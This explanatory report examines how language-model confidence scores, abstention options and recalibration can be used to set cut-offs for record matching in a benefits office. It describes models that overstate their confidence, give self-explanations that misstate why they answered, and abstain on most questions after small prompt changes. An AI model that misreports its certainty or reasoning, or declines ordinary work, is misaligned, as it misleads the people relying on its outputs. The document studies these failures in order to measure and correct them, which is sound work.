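Two studies compared the main methods on text classification, such as sorting film reviews by sentiment or customer messages by topic. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) used the open model Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) used eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters and no reasoning. Both measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score unrelated to correctness gets 0.5, and one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one gets 1.

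| Score | Cost (label alone = 1) | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Cook and Song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | 1.7 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Agreement across samples | 4.0 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over four samples | 6.8 | 0.68 | 0.69 | not tested |
| Probability of "true" when asked to check the answer | not measured | not tested | not tested | 0.74 |

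These are modest numbers, and none of them comes from record matching. An office could get better or worse results on its own pairs.

#### The probability of the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every possible token before choosing one. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.25 for the Kowalska pair, with the other 0.15 spread over other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.25), or 0.71. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates those probabilities anyway.

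The two studies differ on how good this score is, perhaps partly because they computed it differently. Cook and Song compared each label with all the other permitted labels, while Merdjanovska and colleagues used only the probability of the label that the model chose. An office would want the first calculation because it gives a match probability directly.

The score falls to 0.53, barely better than chance, when Qwen3-32B reasons first. The reasoning has probably settled the answer before the model writes the label, so the label gets a probability close to 1 whether it is right or wrong.

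The wording and order of the options can also shift the probabilities, according to the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026). The office can ask twice, with "yes" and "no" swapped, and average the results. Replacing the labels with single letters simplifies the calculation, but it lowered the accuracy of Cook and Song's models by 3 to 6 percentage points.

Access is a bigger obstacle for many offices. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI's and Anthropic's services among those that don't return token probabilities. Posts on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that availability there depends on the model and settings. *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reports that no OpenAI reasoning model has offered token probabilities since o1-preview, while *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that token probabilities work on GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a request for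 the answer in a fixed format, which is how most programs would ask, returned an empty list. An office should therefore test the exact combination of model and settings it plans to use.

Jev, a commercial alternative from the company TypeSafe, has been available since September 2026. It is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option and writes no text. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) gives Jev's price as $0.042 per million input tokens and reports that 4 of 510 labels changed when researchers repeated the same run. Cook and Song measured an AUROC of 0.80 for Jev, the same as for their best open model. TypeSafe promises calibrated probabilities, but *Beyond Ranking* (2026) compared Jev and other models with human judgements of whether a passage was relevant to a search, and found that none of them produced calibrated probabilities without correction.

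#### A stated confidence

The office can also ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. This works with any model and raises the cost by about 70% when the answer is a single label, or about 20% when the model reasons first.

Models reuse a few numbers when they state their confidence. On 872 film reviews, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. This would leave an office very few places to set a cut-off. Leaving out the least confident 23.6% of answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%, but the next available cut-off, needed to reach 98%, left out 39.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues instead used the probabilities of the digits the model could have written to calculate an average score. This produced 630 different values, and leaving out 28.1% of answers was enough to reach 98%. The method needs token probabilities, so an office can't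 use it if its provider withholds them.

The other problem is that confidence scores are often too high, even for strong models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence in the answers it was surest of, but about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it wasn't. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

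Stated confidence seems to do worst on unfamiliar tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model how likely it was to solve each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its average answer was 62%, but it solved only 10%. It still tended to give higher numbers to the problems it went on to solve (AUROC 0.71). An office can use such a score, but only after checking on its own cases how often the model succeeds at each value.

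#### Agreement across samples, models and prompts

Another way to get a score is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use the share of "yes" answers. This needs no special access, but four samples cost four times as much as one and allow only five possible scores. With reasoning off, this method did worst of all. A model that misreads a record tends to misread it the same way every time, so ten identical answers are evidence that the model is consistent but may be weak evidence that it is right. With reasoning on, the AUROC was somewhat better at 0.62, probably because the model can reason differently each time.

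Different models or differently worded questions should make more varied mistakes, but the evidence for this is thinner, and each added model increases the cost. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* combines several models in a record-matching system that found the right record for 98% of North Carolina voters. Its confidence measure is an average of ranks, so a pair with a confidence of 0.9 ranks high among the matches but doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. The measure is good for deciding which pairs a clerk should look at first, but unsuitable for a cut-off on match probability.

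#### A trained probe or classifier

If the office has labelled pairs, it can train a small model to predict whether an answer is right, using the text of the answer or the language model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing the records. A model that uses hidden states is usually called a probe. It adds little computation per pair, but the office must run the language model itself. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025) notes that trained methods often outperform untrained ones but need an annotated dataset. The probe may also learn quirks of last year's records and fail on a new source.

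Fine-tuning the language model itself is another option. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained reasoning models to state better confidences. When the researchers then computed a score from the token probabilities of the confidence digits, its AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.88.

### Letting the model decline

The office's record has a third judgement, "not determined", and the easiest way to get it is to list it among the permitted answers. Moon (2026) found in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that listing it has a very large effect and gives the user very little control.

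Moon tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. The prompt stated a scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and *t* for an abstention. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the models abstained on 91%.

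The value of *t* hardly affected how often the models abstained. With the extra line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less under the stricter rule, when they should have abstained more. Two paraphrases of the same rule produced abstention rates of 10% and 35%. For one version, decisions on 40% of the questions were inconsistent across thresholds, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

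The models might have been unable to estimate how likely they were to be right, so Moon also told them the probability that an answer was correct. They still barely applied the rule, scoring 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also hardly changed their abstention rates when *t* rose.

The largest commercial models may do better. In Kalai and colleagues' test, four leading models abstained more as *t* rose, but at *t* = 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that declined every question.

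Moon then moved the threshold out of the prompt and into a program. The program had each model check its own answer, converted the probability of "true" into an observed frequency using labelled questions, and kept only the answers above *t*. It answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and accuracy rose from 71% to 82% and then 89%. Raising the threshold can't make the program answer more questions, as it sometimes did with the models. The method depends on its labelled questions, though. When Moon fitted the conversion on one set of questions and applied it to a harder set, the method did worse at 0.75 than the simple "I abstain" line.

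Training a model to follow the threshold didn't work well either. After Moon trained OLMo 3, one of the four models, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 17% of the questions at a threshold of 0.3 and 31% at the stricter 0.5. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%.

An office can train a model to defer as one of its possible answers, without having it apply a threshold. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a small classifier to answer YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided"). The examples came mostly from datasets in which one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. For example, "The manager approved one new project" doesn't settle whether the manager approved all of them, so the right answer is TBD.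 The cut-offs stay outside the model, where the user can record and change them. Any YES or NO that scores below its cut-off also becomes TBD.

On 44,597 test cases the classifier was right 83% of the time. It correctly labelled 80% of the cases that should have been TBD. In the other 20%, or 2,872 cases, it answered YES or NO, and its average confidence in the wrong YES answers was 0.74. A learned deferral class therefore doesn't remove the need for a cut-off. Chandrasekaran also found that the model did far better than a version that could only answer YES or NO, but that comparison is rather unfair because TBD was the right answer in almost a third of the cases.

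A deferral class also helps the office tell missing evidence from balanced evidence. Suppose the model gives the Kowalska pair 0.50 for "yes", 0.20 for "no" and 0.30 for "not determined". If the office counts only "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" is 0.71. Another pair with 0.05, 0.02 and 0.93 also gives 0.71, but the model has almost no evidence for that pair. The office should therefore store all three numbers and have its program compare them.

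### Similarity scores and written explanations

Many matching tools return a similarity score from 0 to 1, which measures how alike two names or records look. People easily mistake it for a probability. Two "John Smith" records have a similarity of 1.0 but may well belong to different people, while "Zabrinsky" and "Zabrinski" have a lower similarity but are more likely to match because the name is so rare. A similarity score reflects neither the rarity of the name, which the u-probability captures, nor the base rate. An office can still use similarity as an input to a match weight, with separate m- and u-probabilities for "identical", "nearly identical" and "different".

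A written explanation can also mislead because it reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, as in "the surnames differ by one letter and the dates of birth are identical". In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether such accounts are true. They gave ten record-matching datasets to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B. Along with each answer, the models had to score how much each field had contributed and propose a changed record that would reverse the answer.

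The explanations depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them. They used three styles of prompt and compared the resulting rankings of the fields, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Average agreement was 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude.

The researchers also made the changes that the models had proposed and asked again. When ChatGPT-5 and Claude proposed changes to whole fields, the answer reversed in 71% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. In the rest, the model was wrong about what would change its answer. All three models did worse on records with very many fields, which are also the records a clerk would most want summarized.

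A more reliable method is to change one field at a time and see when the answer changes, but that takes many calls to the model for each pair. The team's tool, Ellmer, uses the model's explanation to choose which fields to change first and cuts the cost by up to a factor of ten.

Ordinary code can fill the "evidence used" field in the office's record by comparing the dates of birth, counting the letters that differ and copying both house numbers. A clerk can check each entry against the records. If the office also keeps the model's own explanation, it should label that explanation as the model's text and shouldn't let a confident tone raise the score.

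## Checking the score against labelled cases, before launch and after

If the benefits office stops payments at a score of 0.95, it needs to know what share of the pairs scored 0.95 really are matches. It can only find out by establishing the true answer for some of its own pairs and comparing those answers with the scores. The answer it treats as correct is called the reference label.

### Drawing the sample

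The sample should come from the pairs the rule will process, after blocking and with the usual missing fields. A supplier's demonstration data will probably have different errors and a different base rate.

A simple random sample wastes most of the labelling. Of 1,000 random pairs, about 20 would be matches and about one would be a false match that the rule accepts. The office does better to label more pairs near the cut-offs and then weight the results back. Suppose that 600 of its 100,000 pairs are in the review band and that it labels 1,000 pairs like this:

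| | Pairs | Labelled | Matches found | Each labelled pair stands for | Estimated matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,898 | 300 | 284 | 6.3 pairs | 1,797 |
| Review band | 600 | 300 | 75 | 2 pairs | 150 |
| Rejected | 97,502 | 400 | 0 | 244 pairs | 0 |

With the weights, the office estimates that 1.9% of all pairs are matches, which is close to the truth. Without them, it would estimate 36%.

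The zero in the last row is weak evidence that no true matches were rejected. If the rejected pairs included 50 true matches, a sample of 400 would miss all of them about four times out of five, and if it found one, the estimate would be 244 missed matches. The office can get a better estimate by dividing the rejected pairs further by score and labelling more of those just below the lower cut-off, where missed matches probably cluster.

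It is also much cheaper to measure the false match share than the false match rate. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of cases needed, which is 4/(*r*²*p*) for an error rate *p* and a relative margin *r*. Measuring a false match rate of 0.1% to within a quarter either way takes 64,000 labelled non-matches. By the same rule, measuring the office's false match share of 5.2% takes about 1,200 accepted pairs. (How certain a given sample allows the office to be matters most when it has promised to stay under an error limit.)

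More elaborate designs also need testing. In *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026) divided 478,307 candidate pairs by score, by which fields agreed, by gender and by how many plausible candidates each record had. They could check their estimates because the true duplicates in their file were known. Their estimate of the overall match rate was off by 4.24 percentage points on average with a sample of 109,479 pairs, and by 9.32 with 34,263.

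Those errors are suspiciously large, since a simple random sample of 1,000 pairs would normally be within about 3 points. They also hardly varied over five repetitions, so they probably come from a fault in the weighting or the design rather than chance. In the three highest score bands, the smaller sample was still within about 1.1 points, which is good enough for checking automatic accepts. An office that wants one overall figure should probably also label a few hundred random pairs and check that the two estimates agree.

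### Labelling from better evidence

A clerk who sees only the same two records as the model can't reliably correct it. Doidge and colleagues note that people outperform linkage algorithms only if they have sufficient or additional data, such as the original handwritten forms. For the Kowalska pair, that could be a payroll record or a reply from Ms Kowalska. The clerk shouldn't see the score while labelling, because it might influence the label.

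A few labelling mistakes matter when errors are rare. If 1% of accepted matches are false and clerks misjudge 2% of pairs in either direction, they will report that about 3% are false. Lam and colleagues treat labels as error-free but acknowledge that real clerks probably make more mistakes on ambiguous records, which their design samples most heavily.

Sometimes part of the data has a strong identifier that can serve as the reference. Doidge and colleagues describe a study that linked laboratory records to children's intensive care admissions. Only 51% of the laboratory records had an NHS number, the patient identifier used in England. Two of the 22 laboratories could supply complete identifiers, so the researchers tested their linkage methods on those two. However, laboratories with complete records may differ from the rest, and whether they do is usually impossible to check.

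### Reading a reliability table

A reliability table groups the labelled cases by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that are true matches. Lam and colleagues used Splink, and their data give a striking example. These are the upper six of their ten score bands:

| Average score | Pairs | Share that are true matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 47,801 | 27% |
| 0.02 | 53,107 | 71% |
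| 0.15 | 52,566 | 73% |
| 0.71 | 46,281 | 89% |
| 0.98 | 45,819 | 98% |
| 1.00 | 45,182 | 99.99% |

The scores are accurate at the top of the range and far too low everywhere else. With the placeholder lower cut-off of 0.20, a rule would automatically reject at least 59,000 of the 229,000 true matches in the file. An office that checked only its accepted pairs would miss this error. The same kind of model was well calibrated on North Carolina voters, so an office needs to make the table for its own records even if the model did well on someone else's.

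Researchers often reduce the table to one number, the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between score and observed share, weighted by the number of cases in each group. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* measured it for RoBERTa, a language model older and much smaller than today's, trained to match products, citations, songs and companies. The error ranged from about 0.004 to 0.055, which seems very good.

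However, RoBERTa gave almost every pair a score close to 0 or 1, so the average gap is a poor guide to the scores in between. On one set of products, the study reports an average gap of 0.019 but a gap of 0.93 in the worst group. Part of the 0.93 may be chance, because some groups probably contained only a handful of pairs. But an office's review band is in the middle of the range, so the office should check the rows around its own cut-offs rather than the average.

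Good calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 2% of the office's pairs were matches and a model gave every pair a score of 0.02, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help find the matches.

### Recalibrating

If the scores are wrong in a consistent way, the office can correct them without changing the model. The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which converts the score into log-odds, divides them by a number *T*, and converts the result back. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.95 becomes 0.81. A *T* above 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling scores towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 pushes scores away from 0.5. The office tries many values of *T* on labelled pairs and keeps the one with the smallest calibration error.

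In the RoBERTa study, temperature scaling reduced the average error by up to 23.83%. The largest reduction, from 0.0193 to 0.0147, was on the set of products mentioned above. The worst gap fell only from 0.93 to 0.85, and a measure that gives large gaps more weight got slightly worse.

Temperature scaling has a single setting, so a modest labelled set is usually enough to fit it. But it never moves a score across 0.5, so it could not repair Lam and colleagues' table, where a score of 0.02 should be 0.71. Platt scaling, an older method, also shifts the log-odds up or down, so it could at least move such scores in the right direction.

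Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the labelled pairs by score and replaces each score with the share of matches among pairs with similar scores, never giving a higher score a lower value. If 40% of pairs scored 0.6 to 0.7 are matches but only 35% of those scored 0.7 to 0.8, it merges the two groups and gives both the combined share. In Lam and colleagues' data, scores around 0.02 would become about 0.71 and scores around 0.15 about 0.73. Those two groups would still be nearly indistinguishable, because recalibration can't add information missing from the original scores.

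Isotonic regression needs more labelled cases because it is more flexible. With only a few, its steps fit noise in the sample. If the top group happens to contain no errors, for example, the method gives it a probability of exactly 1, which is too high.

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* measured the calibration error of several matching systems before and after isotonic regression. The systems included the paper's own, EnsembleLink; fastLink, which like Splink is free software based on Fellegi and Sunter's method; and fuzzylink, which learns from pairs labelled by a commercial language model. One test used North Carolina voters who had moved house. The other involved matching names written in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian or Spanish to their English forms.

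| | Voters, before | Voters, after | Names across languages, before | Names across languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastLink | 0.02 | 0.00 | not reported | not reported |
| Splink | 0.01 | 0.01 | not reported | not reported |
| fuzzylink | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| EnsembleLink | gives no probability | 0.00 | gives no probability | 0.01 |

Fuzzylink's scores became far better calibrated on names across languages, but its ability to tell right matches from wrong ones remained mediocre (AUROC 0.76, compared with 0.87 for EnsembleLink). The labelled pairs in a benchmark also resemble the test pairs, so an office whose next file comes from a different agency shouldn't expect calibration errors this small.

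With any method, the office has to fit the correction on some labelled pairs and judge it on others, because a correction always looks good on the pairs used to fit it. It may also need a separate correction for each kind of question. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a temperature of 2.10 for questions with eleven or more options and 0.94 for one type with two options. If a kind of question has no tested cut-off yet, the program in that paper sets the cut-off to infinity so that it accepts nothing, which is much safer than a default of 0.5.

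### When matches become rarer

A score can be well calibrated in January and badly wrong in June even though the model hasn't changed. For example, the share of true matches among the office's pairs might fall from 2% to 0.2% because the office added a large new list, or because it has already closed the claims found in the first run.

At a base rate of 2%, a match weight of 11.2 meant a match probability of 0.98. The base rate is now 0.2%, so the odds before comparison are 1 to 499 instead of 1 to 49, and the same weight gives odds of only 4.8 to 1, or a match probability of 0.83.

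The share of false matches among those accepted also rises, from 5.2% to about 36%, because the rule now accepts 180 true matches and still about 100 false ones.

If the office knows the new base rate, it can correct the scores with one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Here the factor is 49/499, or about 0.1, and a score of 0.95 becomes 0.65. To bring the score at the cut-off back to 0.98, the cut-off weight has to rise from 11.2 to 14.6. The same correction works for a recalibrated score from a language model, because recalibration builds in the base rate of the labelled sample. The correction assumes that matches and non-matches still look the way they did, which is doubtful if the new pairs come from a different source. In that case the office needs new labels.

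Another approach is to give the score a meaning that doesn't depend on the base rate. Berlin, who works on security software at Cisco, calibrates each new version of a model on harmless cases only, so that 0.1% of them score 0.5 or higher. On credit card transactions not used for the calibration, the figure was 0.1005%. This keeps the cut-offs stable when a supplier retrains its model, and it needs no examples of the rare class. But at a false match rate of 0.1%, 5% of the office's accepted matches were wrong at one base rate and 36% at another, so the office would still have to estimate the base rate before deciding what a match may trigger.

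### Checks that need few labels or none

Labelling is expensive, and sometimes no better evidence exists. Several indirect checks can then estimate some of the errors.

**Negative controls** are records that the office deliberately submits knowing they can't have a match, so any link to one is false. Doidge and colleagues describe a study that linked deaths of mothers to birth records and included 1,046 women whose pregnancies had not ended in a birth. The procedure wrongly linked 124 of them (about 12%) to a birth. Negative controls don't measure missed matches, and they are misleading if their names and dates are cleaner or messier than those in the other records.

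Positive controls are cases known to have a match. In a study that linked prisoners to the death register, the linkage missed 36 of the 311 prisoners known to have died in prison. This measures missed matches, but counting the other 275 as correct overstates the linkage's success if some were linked to the wrong death record.

**Implausible links** take little work to find. Doidge and colleagues mention hospital patients who appeared to have been born twice or admitted after their death. The office could look for one claimant linked to two different people, or for a claimant who attended an appointment while supposedly abroad. These cases are only a fraction of all false links, because most false links look plausible, but they can still show who is affected. Researchers examined patients who seemed to be in two distant hospitals at once and found that false links were associated with premature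 birth and ethnic group. The office should therefore keep a record of implausible links after correcting them.

The office can estimate its matching errors from the match probabilities with one line of code. If it accepts a pair with a probability of 0.98, it expects 0.02 false matches from that pair. Adding 1 minus the probability for every accepted pair estimates the number of false matches, and adding the probabilities of all rejected pairs estimates the number of missed ones. Block (2018) proposed this method for Canada's register of electors in *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model*, but Elections Canada had not yet tested whether the results were believable.

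The sums can be trusted only if the probabilities are accurate. In Lam and colleagues' table, summing the scores gives an estimate of about 1,100 matches among the 53,107 pairs with an average score of 0.02, but those pairs contain about 37,900.

Block tried to get better probabilities by treating the date of birth separately, since it is the one field that shouldn't legitimately change. In a sample of the register, it agreed in 98.77% of true matches, and for a typical date it agrees in about 0.01% of non-matches. Suppose that 1,000 pairs have similar names but different addresses, and that the date of birth agrees in 300 of them. About 304 of the pairs must then be true matches, because only that mixture would produce 300 agreements. This method can check any score that didn't use the date of birth. It fails for twins, who share a date of birth for reasons other than chance.

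Older methods try to separate matches from non-matches by the shape of the distribution of weights. Haque and Mengersen (2020), in *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage*, review one that fits two overlapping curves, one for each group. This method performs well when the curves are far apart, but an office needs it more when they are close together. Haque and Mengersen's own method simulates new agreement patterns from already linked files, so it needs similar linked data.

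**Adding invented records** is a more recent idea. In *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025) generate artificial records that imitate the larger of two files, add them to it, and run the linkage as usual. Any link to an invented record is false. If the office added 4,000 invented records to a file of 40,000 and the rule linked 10 of them, it would expect about 100 false links among the real records at the same rate, or 5.3% of the 1,898 accepted matches.

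On survey data where the true links were known, the estimates made with invented records were off by about 15% of the true value on average, compared with 20% to 200% for summed probabilities. In the most extreme case, the files shared only a few fields, such as sex, birth year and region, and 70% of fastLink's links were false. Summing the probabilities gave an estimate of about 13%, while using the invented records gave about 64%.

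The method did badly in some settings. With four fields to compare, it estimated fastLink's false match share at 63% when the true share was 49%. In another test it estimated 17% when the true share was 7%. It was also unreliable in one Italian region with about 60 records in each file. The method doesn't estimate missed matches. It also probably undercounts false links between relatives, because the invented people have no twins or parents in the real file.

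All of these checks are good at revealing a serious problem. None of them would justify stopping payments automatically without some properly labelled pairs.

### Errors that fall unevenly

An acceptable average can hide a high error rate for some groups. Suppose that 90% of the office's accepted matches concern people with long-established local records, and 3% of those matches are wrong. The other 10% concern recent immigrants, and 25% of those are wrong. Overall, only 5.2% of accepted matches are wrong. A random sample of 300 accepted pairs would include about 30 pairs involving recent immigrants, too few to estimate their error rate precisely, so the office has to sample that group more heavily, as it did with pairs near the cut-offs.

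Such differences are common. Doidge and colleagues report that researchers have associated linkage errors with characteristics including age, gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. Much of the difference comes from the data. Patients without an NHS number are more likely to have missed links, because their postcode may change, and false links, because twins can match on everything else. An Australian linkage of mothers and babies succeeded for 99% of records, but stillbirths and premature births were over-represented among the rest.

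Names also cause matching errors. In the EnsembleLink paper, fastLink and Splink ranked the right record first for about 97% of the North Carolina voters. For names written in other languages, fastLink did so 4% of the time and Splink 3%, compared with 74% for EnsembleLink. The gap would probably be smaller if dates of birth and addresses were compared too. Both programs also failed when first name and surname were swapped and there was little else to compare. A clerk can easily swap them when unfamiliar with a country's naming order.

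The office should therefore make a reliability table for each group it can identify. If it doesn't record ethnicity or migration, it can still split the pairs by missing fields, age of the records and whether the name has been transliterated. If a score of 0.95 is correct 97% of the time in one group and 75% in another, the office can recalibrate the groups separately if it has enough labels, or send the second group to clerks until it has better data.

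Holding every group to the same error limit can reduce the share of cases a model decides. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this on science questions. A small model answered 85% of them with a single threshold, but 48% when the limit also had to hold separately for easy, medium and hard questions. The method is deliberately cautious, and the groups were levels of difficulty rather than groups of people, but an office that takes uneven errors seriously should expect more cases in its review band.

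### Sampling after launch

Once the rule is running, clerks work on the review band, and their decisions become labels without extra labelling work. These labels are not enough for recalibration, because nobody has checked the automatic accepts and rejects, so they cover only the pairs with uncertain scores. Medical researchers have known this problem for decades as verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces how machine learning researchers arrived at the same problem under the name "selective labels".

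The remedy is to check some automatic decisions at random. If the office checks 5% of its accepted matches, it labels about 95 pairs in each run and expects to find about five false ones, each of which represents 20 among all the accepted matches. Checking 5% of the 98,000 or so other pairs would be too much work, but the office can check a few hundred, mostly just below the lower cut-off. It must record the probability with which it chose each pair so that it can weight the results later.

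Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turn this into a continuous procedure. An expert reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and a random few above it, and each error found moves the threshold. Suppose at most 10% of the model's errors should escape review, and the expert spot-checks 5% of confident decisions. An error found in a spot check then raises the threshold 170 times as far as an error found below the threshold lowers it, because the spot-checked error represents many that nobody saw. The procedure can also recalibrate the scores as it goes, using a version of isotonic regression with the same weights.

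The guarantee holds even if the model or the cases change over time, but it assumes that the expert is always right, and its margin depends on how many errors there are. For an office with 100 errors a year and 5% spot checks, the margin is more than 20 percentage points, so a guarantee of 10% would mean very little. It also limits the share of errors that escape review, not the false match share. A small office will probably do better with a fixed spot check and a person who reads the results.

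### Rechecking after a change

The office should repeat the check whenever the model, the prompt, the settings or the data change, even if the change looks minor. The EnsembleLink paper gives an example from a different task, in which language models guessed voters' race from their names. GPT-5.4 mini was right for 73% of voters with reasoning switched off and 33% with reasoning set to high. GPT-4o fell from 75% to 7% when the researchers shortened the prompt to the name and location, mostly because it gave answers outside the permitted list. The same change roughly halved the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5-Plus, while Gemini 3.0 Flash lost less than four points.

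A new version of a model can also behave differently in ways that are hard to predict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared ratings of the same items by old and new versions of models. The items chosen as the top 30% changed by 12 to 35 percentage points more between versions than between repeated runs of one version. The newer model was more lenient in one pair and stricter in another. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise average accuracy while making results on individual cases worse, and that no single signal, including the new model's confidence, reliably identified those cases.

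Before switching to a new version, the office should run both versions on the same labelled pairs, and run the old one twice to see how much its scores vary between runs. It should then look at the pairs that moved across a cut-off. If 40 pairs move from review to automatic acceptance, a clerk can look up all 40 in an afternoon. The new version needs its own reliability table, and until it has one, all its matches should go to review.

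A fixed set of labelled pairs can't reveal later changes in the incoming records. A supplier might start leaving out the house number, for example, or another agency might extend the period its records cover. To detect such changes, the office needs a fresh labelled sample, perhaps every month, and immediately after adding any new source.

Many offices watch the match rate instead, because it is free. But the match rate counts true and false matches together, so it can stay steady while the share of false matches rises. If the rule accepts 1,898 pairs every month, these could be 1,800 true and 98 false matches in one month, and 1,600 true and 298 false in the next, which would triple the false match share to 16%. HMRC's staff overlooked the longer search period for this reason. A sudden jump in the match rate is a good reason to investigate, but a steady rate doesn't show that the false match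 share is unchanged.

Appeals arrive faster than any sample, and they often come with good evidence because the person affected can send documents the office never had. But they are badly biased, because nobody appeals against a missed match that lets a payment continue, and people who didn't understand the letter, or never received it, don't appeal against a false one. A rise in appeals is therefore a warning, but a low number proves little. The office can estimate how much appeals miss by comparing them with the spot checks. If the checks point to about 100 false matches and 40 people have successfully appealed, about 60 people have lost money and haven't got it back. If the proportion who appeal is much lower in one group, the office should start by rewriting the letter it sends them.

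## Setting the cut-offs from the costs of error

The benefits office has so far used 0.95 and 0.20 as placeholder cut-offs. To replace them, it needs match probabilities that are accurate near the cut-offs and an estimate of what each kind of error costs. It can then use simple arithmetic to find the decision with the lowest expected cost for each pair.

### Deriving the cut-offs

Take a pair with a match probability of *p*. If the office accepts it, there is a 1 − *p* chance of a false match, which costs *F*. If the office rejects it, there is a chance *p* of a missed match, which costs *M*. The expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F* for accepting and *pM* for rejecting, so accepting is cheaper when

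*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Now suppose a clerk can review the pair at a cost of *R* and always finds the right answer. A review costs *R* whatever the probability, so the office should accept the pair when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *R*, reject it when *pM* is less than *R*, and otherwise send it to the clerk. This gives two cut-offs:

accept when *p* > 1 − *R*/*F*

reject when *p* < *R*/*M*

Only the ratios between the costs matter, so the office can use the cost of one review as its unit. Suppose a missed match costs as much as 10 reviews and a false match as much as 50. Without clerks, the office needs a single cut-off at 50/60, or 0.83. With clerks, it accepts above 0.98 and rejects below 0.10. At a base rate of 2%, these two cut-offs correspond to the match weights of 11.2 and 2.4 worked out earlier.

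| Match probability | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 0.71 (the Kowalska pair) | 14.5 | 7.1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 47.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every accepted pair has a probability above 0.98, so if the scores are calibrated, fewer than 2% of the accepted matches will be wrong. The review band disappears if a review costs more than *FM*/(*F* + *M*), which here is 8.3. Clerks' mistakes also narrow the band. If 1% of reviewed pairs still end up wrong, the upper cut-off falls to 0.97 by the formula in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026).

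The formulas fail if the score isn't a real probability. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) set the cost of sending an IT support ticket to the wrong team at 5 and the cost of having a person sort it at 1, which gives a cut-off of 0.80. With a simple statistical classifier, however, a cut-off of 0.60 lowered the cost per ticket from 0.56 to 0.47, because the classifier's scores were too low. Gupta's figures imply that about 85% of the tickets scored between 0.60 and 0.70 went to the right team, so their true probability of being sent correctly was above 0.80.

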